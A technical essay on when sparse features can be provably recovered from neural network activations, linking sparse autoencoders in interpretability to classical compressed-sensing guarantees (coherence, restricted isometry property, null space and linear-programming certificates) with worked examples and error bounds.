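# Verifiable guarantees for recovering sparse features from neural network activations under noise

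## Features, dictionaries and what a certificate would have to show

Each layer of a neural network computes a vector of numbers, called the activation, for every token (a word or part of a word) or image patch. Training, rather than a designer, determines what those numbers represent. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out which variables a network tracks internally and how it uses them. A standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network that rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned collection. Researchers interpret these directions as the network's own variables, and some monitor or edit models on that basis, but the interpretation can be wrong. Since the early 2000s, mathematicians have proved that an algorithm can correctly identify the components of such sums despite noise, under certain conditions, but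 it is much harder to show that a real network meets those conditions.

### Activations as sums of directions

The model behind an SAE fits on one line:

x = Dz + e

The activation x is a vector of d numbers, where d is typically a few thousand in a language model. The dictionary D is a matrix whose K columns, called atoms, each have length one. Each atom is a candidate feature, a direction in activation space that may stand for one variable the network represents. The sparse code z gives the amount of each atom in x, and at most k of its K entries are nonzero. The positions of these entries form the support. The noise e is the remainder, x − Dz, and ε denotes its size.

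The equation rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a fixed direction and that the more strongly the concept is present, the further the activation extends in that direction. The hypothesis goes back to word vectors, which represent single words as lists of numbers. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) recounts that in such models the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" roughly equals the difference between "king" and "queen". More recent work treats each whole activation as a sum of a few attribute directions with non-negative weights. In the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all concepts take this form, from a weak one, in which only some do. They regard the hypothesis as useful but only approximate, since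 some representations, such as features spread over several interacting subspaces, do not fit it.

SAE dictionaries usually have many more atoms than the activation has dimensions because of a further hypothesis, superposition, which holds that networks represent more features than they have activation dimensions. At most d directions can be mutually perpendicular in d dimensions, so the features have to overlap. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) illustrate the resulting problem with colours in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*. They assign red, green and blue to three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. A dark red, with a third of full red and no green or blue, lands at the point (1/3, 0). A salmon with full red and two thirds each of green and blue lands at the same point, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel. Allowing only colours with at most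 two nonzero components gives every point a single code again, but excludes salmon and white.

The same holds for activations. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues point out in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) that when there are more atoms than dimensions, infinitely many codes produce the same activation, and only an extra requirement such as sparsity can single one out. Finding that code may also take more than a linear readout. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes linear representation, where the activation is a weighted sum of feature directions, from linear accessibility, where a linear probe can recover the weights. Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that with a million features and 100 active at once, non-linear methods need about 920 dimensions and linear ones about 20,000, while a typical model has 4,096. The two estimates come from growth rates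 with the constants set to one, so they indicate orders of magnitude at best.

Superposition remains unproven for large language models. The usual evidence is that single neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, but Barez and colleagues note that this can happen even in networks with enough neurons for every feature.

### What the noise contains

In signal processing, e often stands for random sensor error that is unrelated to the signal. In a neural network, x is the computed activation itself, not a sensor's measurement of it, so e is the part of x that the sparse model doesn't fit.

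In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the error SAEs make when reconstructing activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They fitted a linear map from the activation to the SAE's error vector on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. The map explained between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. A linear probe explained 70 to 95 per cent of the variance in the error's squared length. Independent random noise would not be predictable in this way.

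Engels and colleagues divide the SAE's error into several parts. Some comes from absent features, directions that a wider dictionary would eventually include. A further linear part seems to persist even at very large widths, if the observed trends continue. No linear map of the activation predicts the remaining non-linear part, which in the middle layers stays roughly constant as the dictionary grows at fixed sparsity. New SAEs trained on this part gave worse reconstructions and less interpretable atoms, so it probably contains few ordinary features that the original dictionary missed. The encoder may also choose a poor code for a given dictionary, but replacing it with an iterative search reduced the non-linear error only slightly, which suggests that most of that error has another cause.

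The proportions also depend on the data. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares SAEs trained on clinical text with the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The clinical SAEs left a smaller error, and a larger share of it was non-linear. The error size ε therefore depends on the network, the dictionary and the kind of text. A guarantee for this kind of error cannot rely on theorems that assume independent random noise. It can use theorems that require only an upper limit on the error's size, but these have to allow for the worst direction the error could take.

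### How a sparse autoencoder computes a code

An SAE produces its code in one pass. The encoder subtracts a learned offset b from the activation, multiplies the result by a matrix W with K rows, and adds a second offset c. This gives one number per atom. A simple non-linear function σ then sets most of these numbers to zero, and what survives is the code. The decoder multiplies the code by the dictionary and adds the first offset back:

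z = σ(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

The offset b only shifts the origin, so the model x = Dz + e applies to the centred activation. The main SAE variants differ in σ. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. TopK keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU keeps a number only if it exceeds a threshold, which the SAE learns separately for each atom.

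Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to reduce the average squared distance between x and x̂. For a ReLU encoder, the loss also includes a penalty λ‖z‖₁, a constant times the sum of the absolute values in the code. Ideally the penalty would count the non-zero entries instead, but, as Barez and colleagues explain, that count has zero slope almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot use it. The atoms need a fixed length because training could otherwise lower the penalty by halving every entry of the code and doubling the length of every atom, without making the code any sparser. The penalty also makes the code underestimate features that are clearly present, an effect called shrinkage. TopK avoids this by limiting the number of active atoms directly.

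The loss has no term for the true features, so its minimum may or may not match them. Even a very small case shows how they can differ.

### Three atoms in the plane

Let d = 2 and take the three atoms a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0, 1) and a₃ = (1, 1)/√2. The activation (1, 1) has two exact codes, a₁ + a₂ and √2 a₃. The second is sparser. If the network's active features were a₁ and a₂, selecting the sparsest code would miss both and incorrectly identify a₃ as active.

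The SAE's loss is also lower for the single atom a₃. Both codes reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the penalty is 2λ for the true pair and about 1.41λ for a₃. A TopK encoder that uses the atoms themselves as its weights, without offsets, computes the values 1, 1 and 1.41. With k = 1 it keeps a₃. With k = 2 it keeps a₃ and one of the others, which gives a reconstruction of (2, 1) or (1, 2) and an error of length 1, although a perfect two-atom code exists. Training can find better encoder weights, but the overlap between the atoms makes this harder.

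Suppose the activation is (1, 0.9). The closest multiple of a₃ is (0.95, 0.95), about 0.07 away. If noise can be that large, the activation could be either a₃ plus noise or a mix of a₁ and a₂ in slightly unequal amounts. Even without noise, a₁ + 0.9 a₂ and 0.1 a₁ + 1.27 a₃ are equally sparse codes for this activation. The classical guarantees exclude such dictionaries by limiting the overlap between atoms, for instance through mutual coherence (the largest overlap between any two atoms) or the restricted isometry property (a limit on how much D can distort the length of sparse vectors).

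When one activation fits more than one dictionary, further activations can help decide between them. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, imagine someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". That one word is enough until the speaker sees a tree alone and has to combine "sidewalktree" with "nosidewalk". Similarly, in the plane, a dictionary without a₁ has to express the activation (1, 0) as √2 a₃ − a₂. This uses two atoms instead of one, and a ReLU encoder cannot produce the negative coefficient. Activations in which the features occur separately are therefore evidence for separate atoms. Peng and colleagues note that the data cannot disentangle two features that always occur together.

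### Four claims about an SAE

When someone reports that an SAE has found a model's features, the statement can mean any of the following:

- Given the dictionary D, the code z has the right support and roughly the right values.
- The dictionary is right, so that its atoms are the directions the network uses.
- Two training runs, on the same model but from different random starting points, arrive at the same atoms.
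- If the reconstruction x̂ replaces x inside the model, the model's outputs stay nearly the same.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues explicitly distinguish the code from the dictionary because different theorems apply to them. The other distinctions matter just as much in practice. In the plane, √2 a₃ and a₁ + a₂ are the same vector, so swapping one for the other leaves the model's output unchanged, but the code is still wrong. Two runs can also agree on the merged atom.

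Experiments with synthetic data, where the researcher knows the dictionary and codes that generated the data, show that good reconstruction does not prove an SAE has learned the correct dictionary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. Three recent SAE designs explained 67 to 73 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, though a TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them in one of the two settings. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on data with 256 features in 64 dimensions. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but no run recovered the whole dictionary to within 18 degrees per feature. Across the ten settings, the median angle between a feature and its nearest learned atom ranged from about 43 to 62 degrees. These SAEs used a plain ReLU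 design and were trained on fairly dense data, with up to eight features active on average, so the result does not show that every SAE would fail.

Someone who monitors or edits a model through its features depends on both the code and the dictionary. Suppose an alarm goes off whenever the amount of a₁ is positive. If an SAE reports only a₃ on the activation (1, 1), the alarm stays silent even though a₁ is active, and an edit that deletes a₃ removes two features at once. An editor also needs features that have a causal effect, which correct geometry does not guarantee. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), up to 77 per cent of the matched features in a degraded SAE and 9 per cent in an excellent one had no causal effect, including some whose direction was almost exactly right.

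### What counts as a certificate

A certificate is a quantity computable in reasonable time from available data, such as the learned dictionary and a sample of activations. It must be sound, meaning that whenever it passes a stated threshold, a bound on the recovery error holds, or holds with a stated probability if the claim concerns unseen inputs. A failed test is inconclusive, because a correct dictionary may also miss the threshold.

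It also has to be efficient, because a dictionary of 16,384 atoms with 60 active at a time has about 10¹⁷¹ possible supports, too many to compare in practice.

Finally, the bound must not be vacuous, meaning that it must exclude something of interest. A bound showing that an atom lies within 180 degrees of a true feature is useless, because this is true of every atom. *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?* (2026) offers certificates for claims about features with margins of a few degrees, but in its trained dictionaries the relevant atoms moved by about 20 degrees between runs and checkpoints. The certificates can therefore be mathematically correct and still give no information about such dictionaries. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) sets its standard in advance. It bounds a language model's loss, computed through the SAE's reconstructions,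 and counts the bound as non-vacuous if it is lower than the loss of uniform guessing. The bound meets this modest standard for three language models, but it concerns only their predictions, and the paper places the interpretability of single features outside its scope.

Many recovery theorems cannot serve as certificates because nobody can check their assumptions. Peng and colleagues assume that activations are exact sparse sums of well-behaved atoms, with at most K features active at once, and that the codes vary enough within every combination of K features. They prove that any smaller exact dictionary must then use at least twice as many atoms on some input. The assumptions concern the true atoms and codes, which a user does not have. The paper therefore presents the sparse model as a postulate and tests its predictions. Successful predictions make the postulate more credible but do not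 prove that a particular atom is correct.

A limited certificate is easy to obtain for the three atoms in the plane. Three comparisons are enough to verify that no two atoms are parallel, so no non-zero activation has two different exact one-atom codes. The check is sound and fast, and it excludes real errors. But it takes the dictionary as given, assumes no noise, and covers only activations with a single active feature. If a₁ and a₂ are active together, the code √2 a₃ passes the check but is wrong.

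## Recovering a sparse code when the dictionary is known (2001 to 2008)

In the plane, comparing the three atoms in pairs was enough to rule out a second one-atom code for the same activation. Results for larger codes and noisy activations come from signal processing, where the dictionary is often known because someone designed it. In *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009) study when the sparsest code is unique and whether an efficient method can find it. The results below assume D is the right dictionary, so for an SAE they concern only the code.

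### Replacing the search for the sparsest code

The task is to find the code z with the fewest non-zero entries that satisfies Dz = x or, when there is noise, puts Dz within ε of x. The direct method tries every atom, then every pair, then every triple, fitting the coefficients by least squares each time, until a combination meets this condition. The number of combinations soon becomes too large to search. The problem is also NP-hard, as Zhao (2013) notes in *RSP-Based Analysis for Sparsest and Least ℓ1-Norm Solutions to Underdetermined Linear Systems*, so nobody expects a fast algorithm that works for every dictionary and every activation, although fast methods can still succeed in favourable cases.

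One such method is basis pursuit, which replaces the number of non-zero entries with the sum of their absolute values, the ℓ₁ norm:

minimise ‖z‖₁ subject to Dz = x

Minimising ‖z‖₁ subject to x = Dz is a linear programme, which standard software can solve even at large sizes. With noise, the constraint becomes ‖x − Dz‖ ≤ ε. The Lasso instead minimises ‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, and for a suitable λ it has the same solution. A ReLU SAE trains on the same kind of loss, but the Lasso keeps the dictionary fixed and solves a new optimisation problem for each activation.

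*Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise* (Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov, 2006) explains geometrically why the ℓ₁ norm tends to produce zeros. The codes z with ‖z‖₁ ≤ r form a solid whose corners and edges consist of sparse codes. As r grows from zero, the solid first touches the flat set of codes that reproduce x, usually at a corner or an edge. A round ball would usually touch that set at a point with no zeros.

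Greedy pursuit builds the code one atom at a time. Orthogonal matching pursuit, the version that Donoho and colleagues analyse, starts with the whole activation as the residual and repeats three steps:

1. Choose the atom with the largest absolute inner product with the residual.
2. Refit the coefficients of all chosen atoms by least squares.
3. Subtract the fit from x to get the new residual, and stop once its length is at most ε.

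For the activation (1, 0.5), the inner products with a₁, a₂ and a₃ are 1, 0.5 and 1.06, so the method chooses a₃ first. The residual is then (0.25, −0.25), which a₁ and a₂ match equally well. If the method picks a₁ next, it returns the code 0.5 a₁ + 0.71 a₃. Both this code and a₁ + 0.5 a₂ reproduce the activation exactly with two atoms.

### When the sparsest code is unique

The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent, meaning that they sum to zero under some set of nonzero weights. The three atoms in the plane have a spark of 3, because no two are parallel but all three together are dependent.

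Suppose that z and z′ are different codes for the same activation. Then D(z − z′) = 0, so the number of non-zero entries in z − z′ is at least the spark, and so is the total number in z and z′. If the number in z is less than half the spark, the number in z′ is more than half, so z is the unique sparsest code.

Finding the spark generally requires another search through combinations of atoms. Mutual coherence μ, the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms, gives a lower limit from pairs alone. Take any s dependent atoms, with Σ cᵢaᵢ = 0, and let cⱼ be the weight with the largest absolute value. The inner product of the sum with aⱼ is zero, so cⱼ must cancel the contributions of the other s − 1 atoms. Each contributes at most μ|cⱼ|, which gives

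|cⱼ| ≤ (s − 1) μ |cⱼ|, and therefore s ≥ 1 + 1/μ

The spark is therefore at least 1 + 1/μ, and any code with fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 non-zero entries is the unique sparsest one. In the plane, μ = 0.71 and the limit is 1.21, so the theorem covers only codes that use one atom.

### When ℓ₁ minimisation finds it

The sparsest code z can be unique without having the smallest ℓ₁ norm. Any other exact code has the form z + h, where h is a non-zero vector with Dh = 0. Adding h can lower the ℓ₁ norm on the support of z by at most the ℓ₁ norm of h there, and it raises the ℓ₁ norm off the support, where z is zero, by the ℓ₁ norm of h there. So z has the smallest ℓ₁ norm if every such h has a larger ℓ₁ norm off the support than on it.

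The null space condition of order k requires that, in every non-zero h with Dh = 0, any k entries hold less than half of the ℓ₁ norm. In *On Verifiable Sufficient Conditions for Sparse Signal Recovery via ℓ1 Minimization*, Iouditski and Nemirovski (2018) state that this is necessary and sufficient for basis pursuit to recover every k-sparse code without noise. It is necessary because, if k entries of some such h hold half or more of the norm, the code made of those entries produces the same activation as the code made of the remaining entries with their signs reversed. The second code's ℓ₁ norm is no larger, so basis pursuit is not guaranteed to recover the first.

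In the plane, every such h is a multiple of (1, 1, −√2). Its entries account for 29, 29 and 41 per cent of the sum of their absolute values. Each share is below half, so basis pursuit recovers every one-atom code. Any two shares add up to more than half, so it fails on some two-atom codes. Given a₁ + a₂, for example, it returns √2 a₃.

Low coherence also guarantees the null space condition. Taking the inner product of Dh = 0 with atom i shows that |hᵢ| is at most μ times the sum of the absolute values of the other entries, and so at most μ/(1 + μ) of the sum over all entries. Any k entries therefore make up less than half of that sum when k < (1 + 1/μ)/2. Below this limit, basis pursuit finds the unique sparsest code. Zhao attributes this result to the first work on when basis pursuit and the search for the sparsest code have the same solution. He also calls the coherence analysis very conservative.

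### Two codes for the same noisy activation

With noise, an exact match is no longer possible, and the relevant question is how far apart two acceptable codes can be. The answer depends on the restricted isometry property (RIP), whose constant δₛ is the smallest number for which

(1 − δₛ)‖v‖² ≤ ‖Dv‖² ≤ (1 + δₛ)‖v‖²

holds for every v with at most s non-zero entries. If δₛ is below 1, D cannot shrink any such vector to zero, so the spark exceeds s.

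Now suppose that z and z′ each have at most k non-zero entries and that Dz and Dz′ both lie within ε of x. By the triangle inequality, Dz and Dz′ are at most 2ε apart. The difference z − z′ has at most 2k non-zero entries, so the lower half of the RIP applies to it:

√(1 − δ₂ₖ) ‖z − z′‖ ≤ ‖D(z − z′)‖ ≤ 2ε

‖z − z′‖ ≤ 2ε / √(1 − δ₂ₖ)

The bound places no condition on the noise except its size, and it holds however the codes were found. If δ₂ₖ = 0.5, the two codes differ by at most 2.83ε.

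Coherence gives a weaker but simpler version of the bound. Cai, Xu and Zhang (2008), in *On Recovery of Sparse Signals via ℓ1 Minimization*, expand ‖Dv‖² into ‖v‖² plus the cross terms between pairs of atoms. For an s-sparse vector, the cross terms add up to at most (s − 1)μ‖v‖², so δₛ ≤ (s − 1)μ. Setting s = 2k, the two-code bound becomes 2ε/√(1 − (2k − 1)μ), which is finite exactly when k < (1 + 1/μ)/2. This is the same limit that guarantees uniqueness without noise, and Babaie-Zadeh and Jutten (2010) state it as a limit for stability with noise in *On the stable recovery of the sparsest overcomplete representations*.

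This becomes a statement about correctness if one of the codes is the true one and the other is the output of some method. A user can count the non-zero entries of the output and measure its reconstruction error, but cannot do either for the true code. The proof assumes that both codes have at most k non-zero entries, so their difference has at most 2k. If the true code has m instead, the difference can have k + m, and the proof requires δₖ₊ₘ to be below 1. In the plane, if the true code is a₁ + a₂ and the method returns √2 a₃, the difference has three non-zero entries and D maps it to zero, so no bound can hold, however good the reconstruction.

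The other assumption about the true code is that it fits x within ε. An SAE's reconstruction error does not establish this, because the SAE may use its atoms to fit part of the noise, which makes its error smaller than the true code's error.

### Error bounds for ℓ₁ minimisation

The two-code bound doesn't apply directly to ℓ₁ minimisation, because with noise the output can have more than k non-zero entries. Candes, Romberg and Tao (2005) solved this problem in *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements*. Let h be the output minus the true code. As before, ‖Dh‖ ≤ 2ε. The output's ℓ₁ norm is also no larger than the true code's, so the absolute values of h's entries off the true support sum to no more than those on it.

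Candes and colleagues then sort the entries of h outside the true support by size and split them into blocks of 3k. Each entry in a block is no larger than the average size of the entries in the previous block, so the later blocks contain only a limited part of h. The rest is in the true support and the first block, which together have at most 4k entries, so the RIP applies to them. If δ₃ₖ + 3δ₄ₖ < 2, the error ‖h‖ is at most a constant times ε. The constant is about 8.8 for δ₄ₖ = 0.2 and 10.5 for δ₄ₖ = 0.25.

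No method can do fundamentally better against arbitrary noise. Candes and colleagues argue that even if the true support were known, least squares on that support would still make an error of about ε.

Their second theorem relaxes the assumption that the true code is exactly k-sparse. If the code also has a tail of smaller entries, the bound gains a term proportional to the sum of their absolute values divided by √k. For δ₄ₖ = 0.2, the error is at most 12.04ε plus 8.77 times that quantity. A small tail therefore doesn't cause sudden failure, but the user needs to know its size, which can't be determined from the activation alone.

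Later work simplified the condition. Candès (2008), in *The restricted isometry property and its implications for compressed sensing*, needed only δ₂ₖ < √2 − 1, or about 0.414. In the form in which Iouditski and Nemirovski quote the result, the absolute errors of all entries add up to at most

4√(1 + δ₂ₖ) / (1 − (1 + √2)δ₂ₖ) × √k ε

for an exactly k-sparse code. The denominator reaches zero at the threshold, so a dictionary that only just passes gets a very weak bound. Other authors raised the threshold to 0.472, 0.497 and 0.5, and then to about 0.62.

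Cai and Zhang (2013), in *Sparse Representation of a Polytope and Recovery of Sparse Signals*, settled the matter with the threshold 1/√2, about 0.707. Below it, the Euclidean error of ℓ₁ minimisation is at most

2√(2(1 + δ₂ₖ)) / (1 − √2 δ₂ₖ) × ε

The threshold is sharp. For any value above it, however close, and for large enough k, Cai and Zhang construct a matrix whose δ₂ₖ stays below that value and a k-sparse code that ℓ₁ minimisation fails to recover, even without noise. Other codes for the same dictionary may still be recoverable. Exhaustive search needs only δ₂ₖ < 1, so the faster method works for fewer dictionaries and also has larger constants:

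| δ₂ₖ | Error bound, search over all supports | Error bound, ℓ₁ minimisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.2ε | 4.3ε |
| 0.4 | 2.6ε | 7.7ε |
| 0.6 | 3.2ε | 23.6ε |
| 0.7 | 3.7ε | 367ε |

The bound for ℓ₁ minimisation by Donoho and colleagues uses coherence instead. If the true code has fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/4 non-zero entries, then

‖ẑ − z‖ ≤ 2ε / √(1 − (4k − 1)μ)

where ẑ is the output. Cai, Xu and Zhang print the condition with "at most" in place of "fewer than", but at equality the denominator is zero, so the inequality has to be strict. The limit is half the one for exhaustive search. With μ = 0.05, the theorem covers codes of up to five atoms, while exhaustive search is stable up to ten.

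Cai and colleagues raised the limit by about 47 per cent, which allows seven atoms in this example. Their error bound is not always tighter, since for four atoms it is 7.0ε, while the older theorem gives 4.0ε. *Further results on stable recovery of sparse overcomplete representations* (Tseng, 2009) also tightened the older bounds under weaker conditions.

### Why random dictionaries allow many more atoms

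When K is much larger than d, some pair of atoms must overlap by at least about 1/√d, so a guarantee based on coherence covers k only up to order √d. At d = 4,096, even for an ideal dictionary with very many atoms, that limit is about 32, or about 16 for ℓ₁ minimisation with noise.

Random dictionaries satisfy the RIP for far larger k. Suppose the entries of D are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance 1/d. For one fixed vector v, ‖Dv‖² is then an average of d independent terms with mean ‖v‖². The probability that it differs from this mean by more than a fraction δ is at most about e^(−cd), where c depends only on δ.

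The RIP has to hold for all s-sparse vectors at once. On one support of s atoms, it is enough to check a fine grid of about Cˢ vectors, for some constant C, since every other vector lies close to one of them. There are at most (eK/s)ˢ supports. Adding up all the ways to fail gives a probability of at most about

exp(s log(eK/s) + s log C − cd)

This is tiny as long as s log(K/s) stays below a small multiple of d. Therefore, with s = 2k, the RIP holds with very high probability for k up to order d / log(K/k). Candes and colleagues write log(K/d) instead of log(K/k), which changes only the constant when K is several times larger than d.

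The two limits differ because the coherence argument is based on the worst case, in which all overlaps are as large as the largest one and add up in the same direction. In a random dictionary the overlaps vary in sign and mostly cancel, which the RIP argument accounts for. If d grows a hundredfold with K/d fixed, the limit from coherence grows tenfold and the limit from the RIP grows a hundredfold.

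An SAE's dictionary is learned in training rather than drawn at random, and several of its atoms may be close together. The theorem shows that good dictionaries are common among random matrices, but not that a particular trained one is good. Iouditski and Nemirovski point out that the explicit constructions then known provably satisfied the RIP only up to order √d. They also describe testing every submatrix as the only available way to verify the RIP for a given dictionary.

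### A small error and the correct support

The support can be wrong even when the error in z is small, because the output can contain many small false entries or lack a small true entry.

An error bound r identifies the support only if the active coefficients are large enough. If each exceeds 2r in absolute value, deleting every output entry of size r or less leaves exactly the support. Inactive atoms have true coefficients of zero, so their output entries have size at most r and are deleted. Entries for active atoms are larger than r and remain.

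Some lower limit on the coefficients is unavoidable. Suppose atom i is active with a coefficient of size β ≤ 2ε. The activation halfway between Dz and the same sum without atom i lies β/2 from both, which is within the permitted noise. Both codes are also sparse enough, so no method can tell from this activation whether atom i is active.

Greedy pursuit comes close to this limit when the coherence is low. In the first step, the active atom with the largest coefficient, β₁, has an inner product with x of at least β₁ − (k − 1)μβ₁ − ε, because the other active atoms subtract at most (k − 1)μβ₁ and the noise subtracts at most ε. An inactive atom has an inner product of at most kμβ₁ + ε. The method therefore picks an active atom if β₁ > 2ε/(1 − (2k − 1)μ).

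Donoho and colleagues repeat this argument for the residual. After each fit, the active atoms not yet chosen keep their original coefficients in the residual, so the same inequality applies if the smallest active coefficient satisfies it. The fit also makes the residual perpendicular to the chosen atoms, so the method never picks an atom twice. It stops after exactly k steps with the correct support and an error of at most ε/√(1 − (k − 1)μ). The stopping rule requires the value of ε.

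Donoho and colleagues prove that if the user of ℓ₁ minimisation deliberately overstates the noise by a large enough factor, every atom in the output belongs to the true support. The output may still miss active atoms, and in an extreme case it may be zero.

These methods often do much better than the theorems guarantee. Donoho and colleagues combined two sets of mutually perpendicular atoms into one dictionary and generated 30,000 noisy signals with one to three active atoms each. The errors stayed well below the bounds. ℓ₁ minimisation placed nearly all of the code's energy on the true support, while greedy pursuit did worse as the noise grew. Donoho and colleagues call their conditions "unduly restrictive" because the proofs cover the worst combination of dictionary, code and noise. However, the experiment used random supports and Gaussian noise, which are much easier than the worst case.

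At the scale of an SAE, the kind of noise matters a lot. Suppose an activation of length 1 in 4,096 dimensions has 60 active atoms out of 16,384, all nearly perpendicular, and noise makes up a tenth of its squared length. Then the noise has length ε of about 0.32, and a typical active coefficient is about 0.12. Against worst-case noise, only coefficients above 2ε, or about 0.63, are certain to be distinguishable from zero, and at most two of the 60 can be that large.

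For Gaussian noise of the same typical length, a bound by Cai and colleagues implies that, with a probability of at least 91 per cent, the noise's inner product with every atom is at most 0.022. Such noise would rarely hide a typical active atom or be mistaken for one. But the errors that Engels and colleagues measured were not independent random noise, so applying the Gaussian figure to them would require evidence about the size of their inner products with the atoms.

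## Tests that can be computed for a given dictionary (2004 to 2011)

The RIP gives guarantees for many active atoms, but nobody can compute it for a large dictionary. Coherence is easy to compute but gives much weaker guarantees. Around 2010, several groups looked for a quantity that they could compute for a given dictionary and that would give stronger guarantees than coherence. To see how many active atoms such tests can cover, suppose that an SAE has K = 4,096 atoms in d = 768 dimensions and uses k = 40 of them for each activation.

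### What coherence can prove

Finding the coherence μ takes one matrix multiplication. The product DᵀD contains the inner products of all 8.4 million pairs of atoms, and μ is the largest absolute value off its diagonal. Without noise, basis pursuit recovers every code with fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 active atoms, so this guarantee covers codes with 40 active atoms only if μ is below 0.0127.

No dictionary of this shape has such a low coherence. The reason is a general fact about square matrices: the squared sum of the diagonal entries is at most the rank times the sum of all squared entries. The matrix DᵀD has rank at most d. Its K diagonal entries are all 1, and no other entry exceeds μ in absolute value, so

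K² ≤ d (K + K(K − 1)μ²), and therefore μ ≥ √((K − d) / (d(K − 1)))

This lower limit, the Welch bound, is 0.0325 for 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, so coherence can certify recovery of at most 15 active atoms, however well the SAE was trained.

Most dictionaries do much worse. The inner product of two random unit vectors in 768 dimensions is typically about 0.036, but the largest of 8.4 million such values is about 0.19. For a random dictionary, the coherence test therefore usually guarantees recovery of at most three active atoms.

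### A linear programme that bounds the null space

Let γ̂ₖ be the largest share of the ℓ₁ norm that any k entries can hold in a non-zero vector h with Dh = 0. The null space condition, which is the exact condition for basis pursuit, requires γ̂ₖ to be below 1/2. Computing γ̂ₖ directly is very hard in general, because it means maximising a convex function over a polytope with an enormous number of corners.

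Iouditski and Nemirovski found an upper bound that a computer can calculate. Choose any matrix Y with the same shape as D. If Dh = 0, then YᵀDh = 0 as well, so

h = (I − YᵀD)h

So h is a weighted sum of the columns of I − YᵀD, with the entries of h as weights. If the absolute values of h's entries add up to 1, the sum of the k largest absolute values in h is at most the largest such sum for any column. Every choice of Y therefore gives an upper bound on γ̂ₖ. The smallest of these bounds, αₖ, is the optimal value of a linear programme, and if it is below 1/2, basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse code.

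The matrix Y is the certificate. Finding a good Y may take hours, but anyone who has it can check the result by multiplying two matrices and adding up the largest entries in each column.

For the three atoms in the plane, if each column of Y is 0.586 times the corresponding atom, every entry of I − YᵀD is at most 0.414. This is below 1/2, so Y certifies all one-atom codes. For any dictionary, setting Y to the dictionary divided by 1 + μ gives exactly the coherence limit. The linear programme optimises over all Y, so the test never certifies fewer atoms than coherence does.

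For k = 1 the bound is exact, so α₁ = γ̂₁, and computing it splits into K separate problems, one per atom, with d unknowns each. Since αₖ is at most kα₁, a user can test whether kα₁ is below 1/2 instead of solving the much larger programme for αₖ, which for the SAE above would have about 34 million constraints and 20 million unknowns.

### The error bound under noise

The same certificate covers noisy activations. Let β be the length of the longest column of Y, and let α < 1/2 be the bound that Y gives. For a true code z and a computed code ẑ, Iouditski and Nemirovski prove that

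‖ẑ − z‖₁ ≤ (2kβ(r + ε) + 2τ + ν) / (1 − 2α)

Here r is the reconstruction error of ẑ, and ε is an upper bound on the noise around the true code. The tail τ is the sum of the absolute values of all but the k largest entries of z. The excess ν is the ℓ₁ norm of ẑ minus the smallest ℓ₁ norm of any code that fits the activation within ε.

Because the formula includes ν, it doesn't require an exact solution of the ℓ₁ problem. It also applies to an SAE's code if the user solves the ℓ₁ problem once to find ν. The user still has to assume values for ε and τ, because they depend on the true code.

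With Y = D/(1 + μ), an exactly k-sparse true code and an exact solver, the bound becomes

‖ẑ − z‖₁ ≤ 4kε / (1 − (2k − 1)μ)

This bound holds up to the full coherence limit, twice as far as the older bound by Donoho and colleagues, but it can easily be vacuous. For a dictionary with the lowest conceivable coherence, 0.0325, and an activation of length about 1 with ten equally strong active atoms, the error bound is 105ε. Setting every coefficient to zero would give an error of about 3.2, the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. The bound is weaker than that if ε is above 0.03.

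### Results on small matrices

Iouditski and Nemirovski compared the tests on random and structured matrices. They also computed an upper limit on the true number of recoverable atoms by searching for a vector h in which k entries hold at least half of the ℓ₁ norm. The search alternates between two easy steps, finding the best h for a given choice of entries and signs, then finding the best entries and signs for that h. Finding such a vector proves that basis pursuit does not recover every k-sparse code.

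| Matrix (dimensions × atoms) | Coherence | Test using α₁ | Test using αₖ | Upper limit from search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, 51 × 256 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Gaussian, 128 × 256 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Gaussian, 230 × 256 | 2 | 14 | 17 | 41 |
| Hadamard, 230 × 256 | 6 | 18 | 18 | 28 |
| Gaussian, 204 × 1,024 | 2 | 4 | not computed | 18 |
| Gaussian, 512 × 1,024 | 3 | 10 | not computed | 61 |
| Gaussian, 921 × 1,024 | 4 | 32 | not computed | 161 |
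| Convolution, 960 × 1,024 | 0 | 5 | not computed | 7 |

The Hadamard matrix consists of randomly chosen rows of a larger matrix whose entries are all 1 or −1 before scaling. The convolution matrix describes the blurring of a small image. Coherence gives no guarantee for the convolution matrix, while the new test's guarantee is within two atoms of the upper limit.

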